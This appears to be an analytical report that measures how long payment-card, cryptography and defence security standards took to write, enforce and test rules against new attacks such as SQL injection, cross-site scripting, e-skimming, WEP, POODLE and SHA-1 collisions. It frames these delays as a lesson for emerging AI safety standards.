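# How long security standards took to cover new kinds of attack, and what that implies for AI safety standards

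## What does it mean for a standard to cover a new kind of attack?

A security standard sets out how organisations should protect computer systems and the data in them. Card companies, defence ministries and the regulators of cars and medical devices rely on such standards, and each one reflects the attacks its writers knew about at the time. Researchers and criminals then find new methods. Typically the standard changes some time later, the change becomes compulsory later still, and auditors eventually, though not always, begin to check compliance. Dates are available for payment cards, cryptography, cars, medical devices and connected consumer products, so these delays can be measured. The delays now matter for artificial intelligence because governments and standards bodies are writing rules for systems whose abilities change much faster than those of a card terminal or a car.

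The delay is hard to measure because "the standard covers this attack" can mean that the text mentions the attack, that ignoring the attack violates the standard, or that someone checks whether organizations have addressed it. These can happen years apart.

### Kinds of attack and single flaws

Many websites keep their records in a database and fetch them with commands in a language called SQL. A site with a search box builds each command from fixed text plus whatever the visitor typed. If the program doesn't check the typed part properly, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a search term, and the database will run it and perhaps return a table of customers' card numbers. This attack is called SQL injection. The flaw that allows it has turned up in many unrelated products because their programmers independently made the same mistake.

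A vulnerability class is a family of flaws that attackers exploit by the same method. Security specialists number classes and individual flaws separately. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives SQL injection, numbered CWE-89, as an example of a type of flaw. A particular SQL injection flaw in a particular product gets a CVE number once it is public.

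How broadly a class of attack is defined affects any measurement of how long standards took to cover it. The *CWE Glossary*, from MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that runs the CWE list, arranges weaknesses in levels, from very abstract "pillars" down to variants that belong to one type of product. If the class were "failure to check input", there would be old rules against it, and standards would seem to have covered SQL injection before anyone had described it. The useful level is what MITRE calls a base weakness, which is still abstract but detailed enough to work out specific methods of detection and prevention, so a standard can set definite requirements. Prompt injection, an attack in which text that an AI system reads acts as instructions and changes what the system does, is roughly at this level.

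### Standards, regulations, audits and certificates

A standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". The *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains that standards are also voluntary under World Trade Organization rules, which call mandatory documents "technical regulations". A regulation in this sense is a rule that a public authority imposes. Regulations and standards are often used together. In EU law, a "harmonised standard" is one that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request to help apply a piece of legislation. Following the standard is one recognised way to comply with that legislation, which is binding.

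Standards also come out of committees. European law requires standards that the Commission requests to be based on consensus, and the international definition of a standard also includes consensus. Consensus has obvious merits, but it means that members who see a new attack coming have to persuade those who don't, or who would have to pay for the defence.

Checking is a separate activity, and *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines its terms. A test determines a characteristic of an object by a specified procedure. An audit is a systematic, independent review of records, statements and other information to establish how far an organisation meets its requirements. Certification is a formal statement by an independent third party that a product, person or management system meets the requirements.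 If the manufacturer issues the statement itself, it is called a supplier's declaration. In accreditation, another body confirms that the laboratory or certifier is competent.

Their example of a water pipe shows the difference between a requirement and a test. A good performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and gives a method for testing whether a sample withstands it. If the standard says only that "the pipe must be strong," each inspector has to decide what "strong" means. Much security writing states requirements in this vague way.

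A certificate covers only the requirements behind it. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a coffee pot whose safety standard deals only with the cord, so the pot can pass and still have a dangerous heating element. Management certificates leave a wider gap. Certification to ISO 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security, covers an organisation's policies and procedures, so a company can hold the certificate honestly while running a website open to SQL injection. Auditors cannot be relied on to look beyond the text. All four compliance experts in *Compliance Cautions*, by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, said that many auditors use it as a line-by-line checklist.

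### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A standard can become binding through contracts. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard for businesses that handle card data. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012), which writes it, leaves all penalties to the card companies. They can enforce it because a shop that wants to take cards needs a bank that belongs to their networks. Under the rules in Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, banks are responsible for their merchants' compliance, and Visa may charge a bank when one of its merchants falls short. This gives the bank a strong reason to require compliance in its contract with the merchant.

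A legislature can also adopt a private standard by reference, as Nevada did in 2009. The statute, in the Nevada Legislature's *Security and Privacy of Personal Information*, requires businesses that accept payment cards in the state to comply with the current version of PCI DSS by the date the standard or the Council sets. Because the statute refers to the current version, any clause the Council adds about a new attack gains the force of Nevada law without another vote.

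The same chapter also requires anyone who keeps personal information about Nevada residents to maintain "reasonable security measures". This is a general duty, a rule that demands reasonable security without naming particular attacks. A general duty does not count here as a written requirement against a class of attack. If it counted as covering every new attack from the day of its discovery, the delay would be zero for every attack discovered after the duty came into force, however little any organisation had done, and the measurement would be worthless. General duties still matter, since a regulator can sometimes use one against a company long before anybody has drafted a specific clause.

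Governments can also use a third method, which is to write a standard into their own purchasing contracts. The US Department of Defense runs a scheme for its suppliers called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The law firm Cooley's *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Final Rule Implementing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Contract Clause* (2025) reports that the department published the contract rule on 10 September 2025, and that contracting officers could put the clauses into new contracts from 10 November. The clause is about as binding as a statute for a firm that depends on defence work, but a firm that sells nothing to the department can ignore the scheme.

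### Five stages and three lags

The date on which a standard covers an attack can vary by years, depending on what counts as covering it. Suppose that in March 2010 a researcher publishes a paper showing that a cheap radio, held near a certain type of electronic hotel lock while a guest opens the door, picks up enough information to open the same door later. In September a trade association names the attack in a leaflet of advice to its members. The hotels' insurers require them by contract to meet a lock standard, and in March 2011 the standard's committee adds a clause saying that locks must resist this attack. Hotels get two years to comply. When the deadline passes, auditors ask each hotel for a letter from the lock's manufacturer and file it. The laboratories don't agree on a test procedure until March 2019. It specifies the radio, the distance, the number of attempts and the pass mark,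 and from then on a lock that fails loses its certificate.

| Stage | What counts | Invented date | Time since recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition date | First public description that a specialist could act on | March 2010 | – |
| Non-binding guidance | Advice that nobody has to follow | September 2010 | 6 months |
| Written requirement | Clause in a binding standard, contract rule or law that obliges organisations to deal with the class | March 2011 | 1 year (writing lag) |
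| Compliance deadline | Date from which failing to meet the clause is a breach | March 2013 | 3 years (binding lag) |
| Working test | Agreed procedure by which an auditor or laboratory must check for the class and can fail someone | March 2019 | 9 years (testing lag) |

Each lag is a plain subtraction. If *R* is the recognition date, *W* the written requirement, *D* the compliance deadline and *T* the working test, then

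- writing lag = *W* − *R*
- binding lag = *D* − *R*
- testing lag = *T* − *R*

The three lags start from the same date, so they overlap and should not be added together. The lock case took nine years in total, not thirteen. The standard responded within a year, but little would have changed for a burglar until 2019, at least in hotels whose lock manufacturers made optimistic claims in their letters. Guidance has no lag of its own, but its date is worth recording because ignorance is a weaker explanation for a missing rule once good advice is in circulation.

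The gap between *W* and *D* is usually deliberate. The PCI Security Standards Council (2021) gives new requirements future effective dates so that organisations do not fall out of compliance on the day a revision appears. Version 4 of PCI DSS was released in 2022, according to *PCI DSS v4 Future-Dated April 2025 Requirements* by the security firm Blackfoot. The Council's *Now is the time for organizations to adopt the future dated requirements* reports that 51 of the 64 new requirements took effect only on 31 March 2025. Until then they were best practice, and a company that had not yet implemented one could mark it "Not Applicable" in its assessment, according to the Council's *When should an entity implement PCI DSS requirements noted as best practices*. Dating protection from the 2022 text would therefore credit merchants with new defences, most of which were not yet required. For such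 a clause, the testing lag also cannot be shorter than the binding lag, even if the testing procedure is published with the clause, because no assessor can fail anybody on it before the deadline.

The gap between *W* and *T* is less often deliberate, and the American defence scheme, CMMC, is a real example of it. The National Law Review points out that some of the underlying security requirements were nearly a decade old when the contract clauses arrived in November 2025. CMMC left those requirements unchanged and added assessment and verification, which are being phased in. Under the schedule in Greenberg Traurig's *CMMC contract clauses finalized*, the first year concentrates on suppliers' self-assessments, the second brings in third-party certification for the middle of three levels, and the requirements extend to all contracts only in the fourth. These dates concern a whole body of security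 rules rather than one vulnerability class, so they do not give a testing lag in the strict sense, but they make the lock story look less contrived.

Some cases have no end date yet. If the laboratories in the invented case had still not agreed on a procedure in December 2026, we would know only that the testing lag was more than sixteen years. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving censored cases out would make the average lag too short, since they tend to be the slow ones. Imprecise dates cause a smaller problem. When a source gives only years, "2012 to 2015" can mean anything from just over two years to just under four.

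### Where the clock starts

The length of a lag depends on which date is chosen as the moment the attack was recognized. In the lock case, one could count from the paper (March 2010), from the leaflet that named the attack (September 2010), or from the first big theft, say a gang emptying forty hotel rooms in March 2012. The writing lag is one year counted from the paper, six months from the leaflet, and minus one year from the theft, because the standard's text would have been written before the theft happened. The testing lag changes much less in proportion, from nine years to eight and a half or seven, because it is longer to begin with.

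The delay in each case below runs from the first public description of the attack that a specialist could act on. The description must explain the method well enough for a competent engineer to reproduce the attack or start building a defence, so vague warnings don't count. What an intelligence agency or a gang knew privately doesn't count either, because a committee cannot write a clause against a method it has no way of knowing about. The date the attack was named is a worse starting point because it depends on fashions in vocabulary. The date of the first major theft is also worse, because it depends on when criminals chose to use the method and whether the victim admitted the theft.

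Measuring the delay from the first published description of an attack is a little unfair to the people who write standards. Researchers publish many attacks that never become a serious threat, and it is only clear later which ones mattered. A standard with a clause for every published attack would be unusable, so some of the delay is sensible waiting. This report therefore also gives later dates, such as when an attack was first named or first used in a large theft, wherever they would change the conclusion.

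These lags differ from the time it takes to patch a flaw. A patch removes one flaw from one product, and patch time is measured from the flaw's discovery or disclosure until the fix is available, or until users have installed it. A software company might fix every reported SQL injection flaw within a week even though no rule mentions SQL injection. And even after a rule covers SQL injection and its deadline has passed, programmers who have never heard of the rule still write the same flaw into new products.

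## How long did attacks on websites take to enter the payment-card rules?

PCI DSS, the card companies' security standard, is a good first case because its versions have exact dates and ignoring it can cost money. Specialists already knew about SQL injection and a related attack, cross-site scripting, when the card companies issued the first joint version in 2004. E-skimming, which copies card details from a payment page as the shopper types them, drew attention about a decade later. By then, a council maintained the standard and revised it regularly.

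### SQL injection

Suppose a shop lets customers look up an order by typing its number, which the program adds to its database command:

`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE order_number = 5512`

A customer who types `5512 OR 1=1` instead of `5512` produces this:

`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE order_number = 5512 OR 1=1`

The database now looks for every order where the number is 5512 or one equals one. The second condition is always true, so the customer gets a list of everybody's orders. The database is working as designed, because the command is valid and nothing in it marks which part came from the programmer and which from the customer.

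Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's input to the database separately. The programmer writes `SELECT item FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`, and the database works out what that command does before it receives any input. Whatever the customer types can then only replace the question mark. If the customer types `5512 OR 1=1`, the database looks for an order with that entire text as its number and finds none. Programmers can also try to filter dangerous characters out of the input, but then they have to think of every dangerous character for every box on the site.

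*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), published in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998, showed how a visitor could "piggyback" extra commands onto a website's database query. eWeek (2009) treats it as the probable first public mention of this method, SQL injection. Some Microsoft pages already had a filter that neutralised quotation marks, which stopped the attack in boxes for names. It still worked in boxes for phone numbers, because numbers need no quotation marks. The article recommended preventing the attack by passing the visitor's input as parameters. By the author's account, a colleague had warned Microsoft and was told there was no problem. The article easily meets the test for a recognition date because it gives worked examples and a defence, although the author had tried only one database product and asked readers whether others were vulnerable.

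At that point Visa had no compulsory programme to add a clause to. According to Ricker's *Implementing Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program* (2004), Visa imposed its own security rules on merchants in June 2001. An early set of audit procedures survives because Baines posted it to a mailing list for university security staff on 30 June 2003, in *Visa CISP*. Visa's *Security Audit Procedures and Reporting* required a careful review of software written in-house for "any potential coding vulnerability". This general requirement would have covered SQL injection only if the reviewer knew about it.

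By then, a reviewer could have learned about web attacks from several sources. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer group, published its first list of the ten most critical web flaws on 13 January 2003. *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities* (Webster, 2003) reported that the group found these flaws "surprisingly common" and within reach of unsophisticated attackers. *Web Application Security* (Landsmann and Strömberg, 2003), a thesis from Stockholm, was entirely about defences against SQL injection. The US Federal Trade Commission had also used its general powers to pursue the clothing company Guess over such a flaw.

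The written requirement came on 15 December 2004 with version 1.0 of PCI DSS, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004). Under requirement 6.5, companies must follow secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's when they develop web software, and must prevent ten common flaws, including "Injection flaws (e.g., SQL injection)" (item 6.5.6). The ten items are the headings of OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004), an "awareness document" that companies were free to ignore. Merchants had to comply with the list once the card companies copied it into their contracts.

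The writing lag is therefore ten days short of six years. OWASP published its first list about four years into that period, and the card companies adopted the idea less than two years later. For the smallest merchants in Visa's own programme, a slightly shorter lag, still between five and six years, is defensible. On Visa's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire for Level 3 Merchants* (2004), they had to answer yes to a question covering SQL injection. The form is dated only by year, but its numbering follows the older programme, so it probably came before PCI DSS.

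The first compliance deadline for version 1.0 was 30 June 2005, though accounts differ on what fell due that day. In CU Times' *Visa, MasterCard Team Up for More Secure Card Data* (2005), executives of the two companies said most merchants had to comply and prove it by then. According to Schuman (2005), in *Retailers Facing Critical IT Security Deadline*, the requirements already applied, and only the audits and the fines of up to $500,000 were new. Digital Transactions reported that the standard applied to all merchants but that only some online retailers had to demonstrate compliance by June.

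Some firms also had earlier dates under Visa's own rules. *CardSystems Exposes 40 Million Identities* (Schneier, 2005) points out that the card processor CardSystems, which lost control of about 40 million card accounts, should have met those rules by 30 September 2004. The June date is still the best one for the joint standard, because breaking the rules had consequences from then on. It gives a binding lag of 6.5 years, though Schuman's account could support 6.0.

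Requirement 6.5 covered how programmers should write code, and Requirement 6.6, added in 2006, covered the websites that merchants were already running. It called for merchants either to review the code or to put a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests that look like attacks, in front of the site. This was only best practice until 30 June 2008, when it became mandatory, nine and a half years after the Phrack article. CGISecurity's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Mandate Stresses Importance of Web Application Security* reports that the Council explained in April 2008 what would count as a review. It accepted four methods, ranging from a person reading the source code to an automated scan of the site. A merchant could still buy the firewall and never look for the flaw, so the requirement was not a working test for SQL injection.

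The rules look much better if the delay is counted from when criminals began using SQL injection widely instead of from when the attack was published. Tom Cross of IBM told eWeek in 2009 that criminals had only recently learned to make money from it on a large scale. IBM counted 5,000 attacks a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009. One company's counts are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the clause was more than three years old when attacks surged. Many websites were still vulnerable. Some years later, in Dark Reading's *PCI Releases PCI DSS E-Commerce Security Guidelines*, Bob Russo, the Council's general manager, still called SQL injection one of the most common ways to compromise an online shop.

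### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting also makes software treat data as code, but the code runs in a visitor's browser instead of the shop's database. When a shop publishes customer reviews, text written by one person appears on a page that other people open. If a review contains a script and the site does not make it harmless, every reader's browser runs the script as though the shop had written it. The script can then read what is on the page or act in the reader's name. To prevent this, the site converts the characters that would start a script into a form that the browser displays as text.

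The starting date is less certain than for SQL injection. A reasonable choice is 2 February 2000, when the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for security warnings, issued advisory CA-2000-02 on the problem. Any earlier description would make the lag longer. By January 2003 the attack was familiar enough to rank fourth on OWASP's first list, according to SecurityWeek.

PCI DSS 1.0 lists both cross-site scripting (item 6.5.4) and SQL injection. Counted from the CERT advisory, the writing lag for cross-site scripting is 4.9 years and the binding lag is 5.4 years. Small merchants could easily have missed the item, however, because the form that accompanied the standard, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Self-Assessment Questionnaire* (2004), has a yes-or-no question about SQL injection but none that mentions cross-site scripting. Its closest question is whether the developers took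 account of guidelines such as OWASP's.

### E-skimming

A shopper's browser builds a checkout page from code sent by the shop and code sent directly by companies that supply chat windows, advertising or visitor statistics. A script on the page can normally read whatever the shopper types there, including a card number. In e-skimming, a thief alters one of these scripts or adds a new one, so that it sends a copy of the card details elsewhere while the purchase goes through as usual. The thief doesn't need access to the shop's database, so encrypting the card numbers stored there doesn't prevent the theft.

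Reports of skimming code in online shops go back to 2015. In October 2016 the security firm RiskIQ described the method in detail and named it Magecart, a name later used for a set of criminal groups. October 2016 is therefore a cautious starting date. The attack became famous in 2018, when thieves altered a chat tool that another company supplied to Ticketmaster and a script on British Airways' own site. Man and Zitomer's slides about the new requirements, *6.4.3 & 11.6.1*, also date the first major Magecart attack to 2018.

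Under Requirement 11.5 of the 2004 standard, merchants already had to monitor their own critical files for unauthorised changes. This might have caught an altered script on the merchant's server, but it could not detect changes to a script that went directly from a supplier to the shopper's browser.

Version 4.0 of PCI DSS closed that gap in March 2022 with two requirements. Under 6.4.3, a merchant must keep a list of all scripts on its payment pages with a written justification for each, confirm that each is authorised, and make sure nobody has tampered with it. Under 11.6.1, the merchant must have a mechanism that alerts it when someone changes the scripts or the security settings sent with the page. The mechanism must examine the page as the shopper's browser receives it, because checking the merchant's own server would miss what other companies deliver.

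Both requirements were only best practice until 31 March 2025. Counting from October 2016, they took about 5.5 years to be written into the rules and about 8.5 years to become binding. Counting from the British Airways theft, which came to light in September 2018, they took about 3.6 and 6.6 years.

On 30 January 2025, two months before the deadline, the Council announced that it would remove requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1 from Self-Assessment Questionnaire A, the form for merchants who leave all electronic handling of card data to other companies (Malone, 2025, *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*). Merchants who wanted to use the form would instead have to confirm that attackers could not use scripts on their site against their e-commerce systems. The new version took effect on 31 March 2025, the same day as the two requirements.

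The Council made the changes because of feedback that the requirements were complex to implement. Lauren Holloway, its director of data security standards, said in a podcast from the PCI Security Standards Council (2025) that smaller merchants especially found them challenging. Malone said the changes "do not remove or diminish the underlying requirements", which remain in the standard. The Council also pointed out that it only supplies the forms, while card companies and banks decide what proof a merchant must give.

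That reply is correct about the text, so 31 March 2025 stands as the compliance deadline. It is less reassuring about practice. Outsourcing payment doesn't remove the danger, because many shops show the payment company's form in a frame inside their own page. A malicious script on the surrounding page can put a false form in its place. Man and Zitomer accordingly warn that scripts which create such frames are especially exposed. (Zitomer manages products for this kind of defence, so he has an interest in merchants taking the warning seriously.)

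How much the substitution weakened the rule depends on how a merchant arrives at the confirmation. Under the Council's later clarification, the merchant can use protective techniques such as those in 6.4.3 and 11.6.1, or have someone else do so, in which case little has changed. Or the payment company can confirm that its product protects the page against script attacks if the merchant installs it as instructed. That confirmation may well be true, but the merchant has not tested the protection, much like the invented hotel that files a letter from its lock manufacturer.

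### Was the established rulebook any faster?

| Attack | Recognition date | Written requirement | Compliance deadline | Writing lag | Binding lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 25 December 1998 | 15 December 2004 (6.5.6) | 30 June 2005 | 6.0 years | 6.5 years |
| Cross-site scripting | 2 February 2000 | 15 December 2004 (6.5.4) | 30 June 2005 | 4.9 years | 5.4 years |
| E-skimming | October 2016 | March 2022 (6.4.3, 11.6.1) | 31 March 2025 | 5.5 years | 8.5 years |

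A written rule on e-skimming came no faster than rules on the older attacks, and it took longer to become binding. The delay before the rule was written falls between those for SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and the differences are small enough that another choice of starting date could reverse them. The delay before the rule became binding was two years longer than for SQL injection and three years longer than for cross-site scripting. The two older attacks entered the same document on the same day, so the comparison covers only two decisions, which is too few to establish a general rule about old and new standards.

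The comparison makes the established rulebook look better than it should. Visa's compulsory programme did not exist for the first two and a half of the six years it took to cover SQL injection. The clause took at most three and a half years from June 2001, when the programme was in place. Covering e-skimming took five and a half years, even though the Council had been running for about a decade when RiskIQ described the attack.

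Most of the difference in how long the rules took to become binding comes from the grace period, which was six and a half months for the 2005 deadline and three years for the 2022 rules. But the 2005 grace period understates how long merchants took to comply. Computerworld's *Retailers fail to pass security test* (2006) reported that most large merchants still did not comply a year after the deadline. Visa told Digital Transactions that 39% of its largest merchants complied in June 2007, up from 18% about a year earlier. Business Travel News' *Merchants Accept Data Rules* reported that the share reached nearly two-thirds that September, just before Visa began fining banks $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not proved its compliance.

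Those figures are for the whole standard, not the clause on SQL injection specifically. Still, counting until most of the largest merchants had shown compliance, the delay for SQL injection was nearly nine years. The e-skimming figure would need the same correction, because some shops were probably not ready on 31 March 2025.

In the Council's defence, e-skimming was harder to write a rule for than SQL injection. In 2004 the card companies could copy a finished list, and the fix for SQL injection had been known for six years. Horner and Hyslip, in *SQL Injection*, call the countermeasures relatively simple compared with those against viruses. To stop e-skimming, a shop has to track code that other companies write and may change at any time. Man and Zitomer compare four technical approaches and find drawbacks in all of them. For instance, the controls built into browsers are free but complex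 to manage, and scanners that visit the page from outside can miss an attack.

Difficulty explains the long grace period better than it explains the wait for written requirements. The revision process itself may have added to that wait. Shops were losing card numbers to e-skimming throughout, but the Council published the requirements against it in a major version with 62 other new ones, and gave them the same deadline as all the others it had postponed.

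Merchants had clear instructions for only part of the three years they were given. The PCI Security Standards Council says it announced a task force on the two requirements in November 2024 and published detailed guidance only in the last weeks before the deadline. In 2008, the Council explained requirement 6.6 about two months before it became compulsory.

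## How long did broken encryption stay permitted?

The clauses on SQL injection and e-skimming gave merchants new duties. Security standards also approve methods, such as a type of encryption, and occasionally researchers break one. The committee then has to withdraw its approval, and the affected companies may have bought their equipment because of it. In these cases the written requirement is the clause that bans the method, and the compliance deadline is the first day on which using it is a breach.

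### WEP

Wi-Fi sends data by radio, so anyone nearby can pick it up. The first protection against this was Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), from the late 1990s. WEP feeds a secret key and a changing 24-bit number into a cipher called RC4, which produces a stream of random-looking bits. The sender combines this stream with the message and transmits the result along with the number. The receiver, who also has the key, rebuilds the stream and uses it to recover the message.

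A 24-bit number has only about 16.8 million values. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, calculated that a busy network would use them all in less than half a day. After that the keystreams repeat, and an eavesdropper who knows the content of one message can read any other message encrypted with the same keystream.

Within weeks, *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* (Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir, 2001) described a worse flaw, in which certain values of the number leak information about the secret key. An eavesdropper can often guess the first byte of a message and so work out the first byte of the stream. With one of the leaky values, that byte points to the correct byte of the key about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for a random guess. Over enough such messages, the correct byte turns up more often than any other, and the eavesdropper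 moves on to the next byte of the key. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the key, so longer keys barely help.

The paper by Fluhrer and colleagues was circulating on a security mailing list by 3 August 2001, which is the recognition date used here. Three days later, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin reported in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP* (2001) that they had recovered a working network's key just by listening to its traffic, with the administrator's permission. Counting from the July paper instead would add less than a month to the lags.

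In 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, the manufacturers' association, introduced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) to replace WEP. The first version of PCI DSS, which Visa issued in December 2004, still permitted WEP, but merchants had to combine it with WPA, a virtual private network or SSL, and change the WEP keys every quarter. Version 1.1, the *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2006), kept these rules and added others, including a minimum key length of 104 bits, although Fluhrer and colleagues had shown five years earlier that longer keys made little difference.

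The PCI Security Standards Council (2008) banned WEP in version 1.2, released on 1 October 2008. Its *PCI DSS Wireless Guideline* (2009) states that merchants could not install new WEP networks after 31 March 2009 or use existing ones after 30 June 2010. The ban's writing lag is therefore 7.2 years and its binding lag is 8.9 years.

Those figures slightly overstate the card companies' delay. If the conditional clause of 2004 counts as the written requirement, the writing lag falls to 3.4 years and the binding lag, measured to the June 2005 deadline, falls to 3.9 years. A merchant who followed that clause exactly had a second layer of encryption over the card numbers, so breaking WEP alone would not have exposed them. But this protection depended on merchants reading the conditions as well as the permission to use WEP.

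### The TJX theft

TJX, an American clothing retailer with about 2,400 stores, used WEP in its stores. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention* (2007), TJX believed that the intruder first got in during July 2005 through the wireless networks of two American stores, possibly from outside two stores in Miami. This was almost four years after researchers had broken WEP and weeks after the first PCI DSS deadline. TJX found suspicious software on its systems in December 2006. Early estimates were that 45 million cards were affected, and American Banker later reported 100 million accounts.

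In a November 2005 email that came out in court, TJX's chief information officer, Paul Butka, told colleagues that the company could comply with PCI DSS without its planned upgrade to WPA. He suggested deferring some of the spending if everyone agreed that the risk was small. In the fuller text that eWEEK printed, he also called WPA "clearly best practice" and thought it might one day become a PCI requirement. He was right about compliance only if the stores also had one of the other protections that the 2004 clause required.

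The missing ban on WEP doesn't fully explain the theft, because TJX might have ignored a ban. According to court references to a forensic audit, the company met only three of the standard's twelve groups of requirements. It also stored the full contents of cards' magnetic stripes, which the standard already prohibited. Still, Butka's email is unusually direct evidence that a company consulted the text of a standard when deciding whether to replace a weak system.

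The ban appeared about 21 months after the theft became public. Bob Russo, the Council's general manager, said it was not a specific reaction to the breaches at TJX and other retailers. In Digital Transactions' *The Coming PCI Update*, he added that it was not clear whether WEP had been at fault at TJX, and that WEP had proved less secure over the years than people first thought. The timing fits his account, since the Council revised the standard every 24 months and version 1.1 had come out before TJX discovered the intrusion. It fits a reaction equally well, because version 1.2 was the first revision after that discovery. Early in 2008 Russo had told American Banker that the Council had received considerable feedback on wireless security "in recent months", and it is hard to believe that none of it concerned TJX.

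Regulators enforcing general legal duties acted against TJX before the ban on WEP took full effect. In September 2007 the Canadian federal and Alberta privacy commissioners found that the company had failed to make reasonable security arrangements, partly because it had relied on WEP, although Canadian law didn't mention WEP. The finding came a year before the Council published its ban and almost three years before the ban fully applied. The law firm Proskauer reported in 2009 that a settlement with 41 American state attorneys general required TJX to use WPA or something equivalent. But these measures applied only to TJX, and they came after the card data had been stolen.

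### SSL and early TLS

Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Its successor is Transport Layer Security (TLS), and "early TLS" usually means version 1.0, from 1999. PCI DSS named SSL as an example of strong encryption from the beginning, and SSL was one of the protections merchants could add on top of WEP. The Council's 2009 wireless guideline still recommended SSL 3.0, which was reasonable at the time because the older SSL 2.0 supported weaker ciphers.

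In October 2014 researchers at Google published an attack on SSL 3.0 called POODLE. The attacker must be able to intercept and alter traffic between a browser and a website, for example on a café's Wi-Fi, and make the browser send many requests. The attacker first disrupts the connection so that both sides fall back from the newer TLS to SSL 3.0, which works if neither has disabled the old version. SSL 3.0 pads the end of a message and doesn't check most of the padding, so the attacker can replace the padding with a copy of an encrypted block from elsewhere in the message. The website accepts the altered message about once in 256 attempts, and each acceptance reveals one byte. A few thousand requests are enough to read the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

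The Council responded quickly this time. Version 3.1 of PCI DSS, published in April 2015, barred the use of SSL and early TLS as a security control after 30 June 2016. In December 2015 the Council postponed that date to 30 June 2018 (Gray, 2015, *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*). Counted from POODLE, the writing lag was half a year, and the postponement lengthened the binding lag from a planned 1.7 years to 3.7 years.

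For the part of the ban that covers TLS 1.0, a better starting point than POODLE is September 2011, when two researchers demonstrated an attack called BEAST. POODLE exploits a flaw in the design of SSL 3.0 that TLS 1.0 doesn't share, although some products implemented TLS badly enough to be vulnerable too. BEAST works because an eavesdropper on TLS 1.0 can predict a value that goes into the encryption of the next message, and so can test guesses about an earlier one. TLS 1.1 had removed this weakness in 2006. Measured from BEAST, the writing lag is 3.6 years, the planned binding lag 4.8 years and the actual binding lag 6.8 years. Browser makers found a way to blunt BEAST without changing the protocol, which partly excuses the slower start.

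In *PCI DSS Dials Back on SSL/TLS 1.1 Requirement* (Kerner, 2015), Jeremy King, the Council's international director, gave two reasons for the postponement. The first was that "we're not seeing criminals accessing cardholder data through these vulnerabilities". This deserves some weight, because a thief with a choice would use SQL injection, which can empty a database, rather than POODLE, which extracts one byte at a time from one customer whose connection the attacker already controls. But the absence of known thefts is weaker evidence here than it would be for a break-in, because someone who decrypts a customer's traffic in a café leaves little for the shop's investigators to find. WEP also stayed permitted long after thefts through it were known, which suggests that known thefts were not what brought deadlines forward.

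King's other reason was that merchants had started examining their systems and found that the change would affect their business much more widely than expected. He said the original date had become "challenging for virtually everyone". An online shop that switches off an old protocol turns away customers with old browsers, and a physical shop may have terminals that nobody can update. Rob Sadowski of the security company RSA told Kerner that some older hardware would be very difficult to patch, but that online shopping, one of the most exposed areas, had already moved or should be well on the way.

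If Sadowski was right, the Council could have kept the 2016 deadline for online shops and moved it only for the rest. Gray agreed that online shops were the most susceptible and advised them to upgrade immediately, but the new deadline applied to them too. The Council still required banks, payment processors and other service providers to offer a secure version by June 2016, so that merchants who were ready could use it.

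The automated scans that many merchants had to pass already detected SSL. Its flaws scored 4.3 on the usual ten-point severity scale, and a merchant normally had to fix anything that scored 4.0 or above and be scanned again. Until the new deadline, though, a merchant could give the scanning company a written plan for replacing SSL, and the company would record an exception.

Payment terminals in shops have no final date for dropping the old protocols. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2018), a terminal could keep using them after June 2018 if someone could verify that no known attack worked against it. The proof could be a statement from the terminal's manufacturer, and the merchant had to obtain new proof whenever researchers found a new flaw. Terminals are less exposed than browsers because an attacker can't easily make one send thousands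 of requests.

### SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint. A digital signature is normally made on the fingerprint, not on the file itself. If someone can produce a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2<sup>80</sup> computations. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2<sup>69</sup>, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still more than anyone was likely to attempt, so users were warned well before the attack became practical.

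In March 2006, NIST, whose cryptographic standards bind American federal agencies, told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical and said they must use stronger functions after 2010. In January 2011, NIST's Special Publication 800-131A allowed agencies to keep creating SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013, though it discouraged this. The writing lag was 1.1 years. The planned binding lag was 5.9 years, but the actual one was 8.9 years, the same as for WEP.

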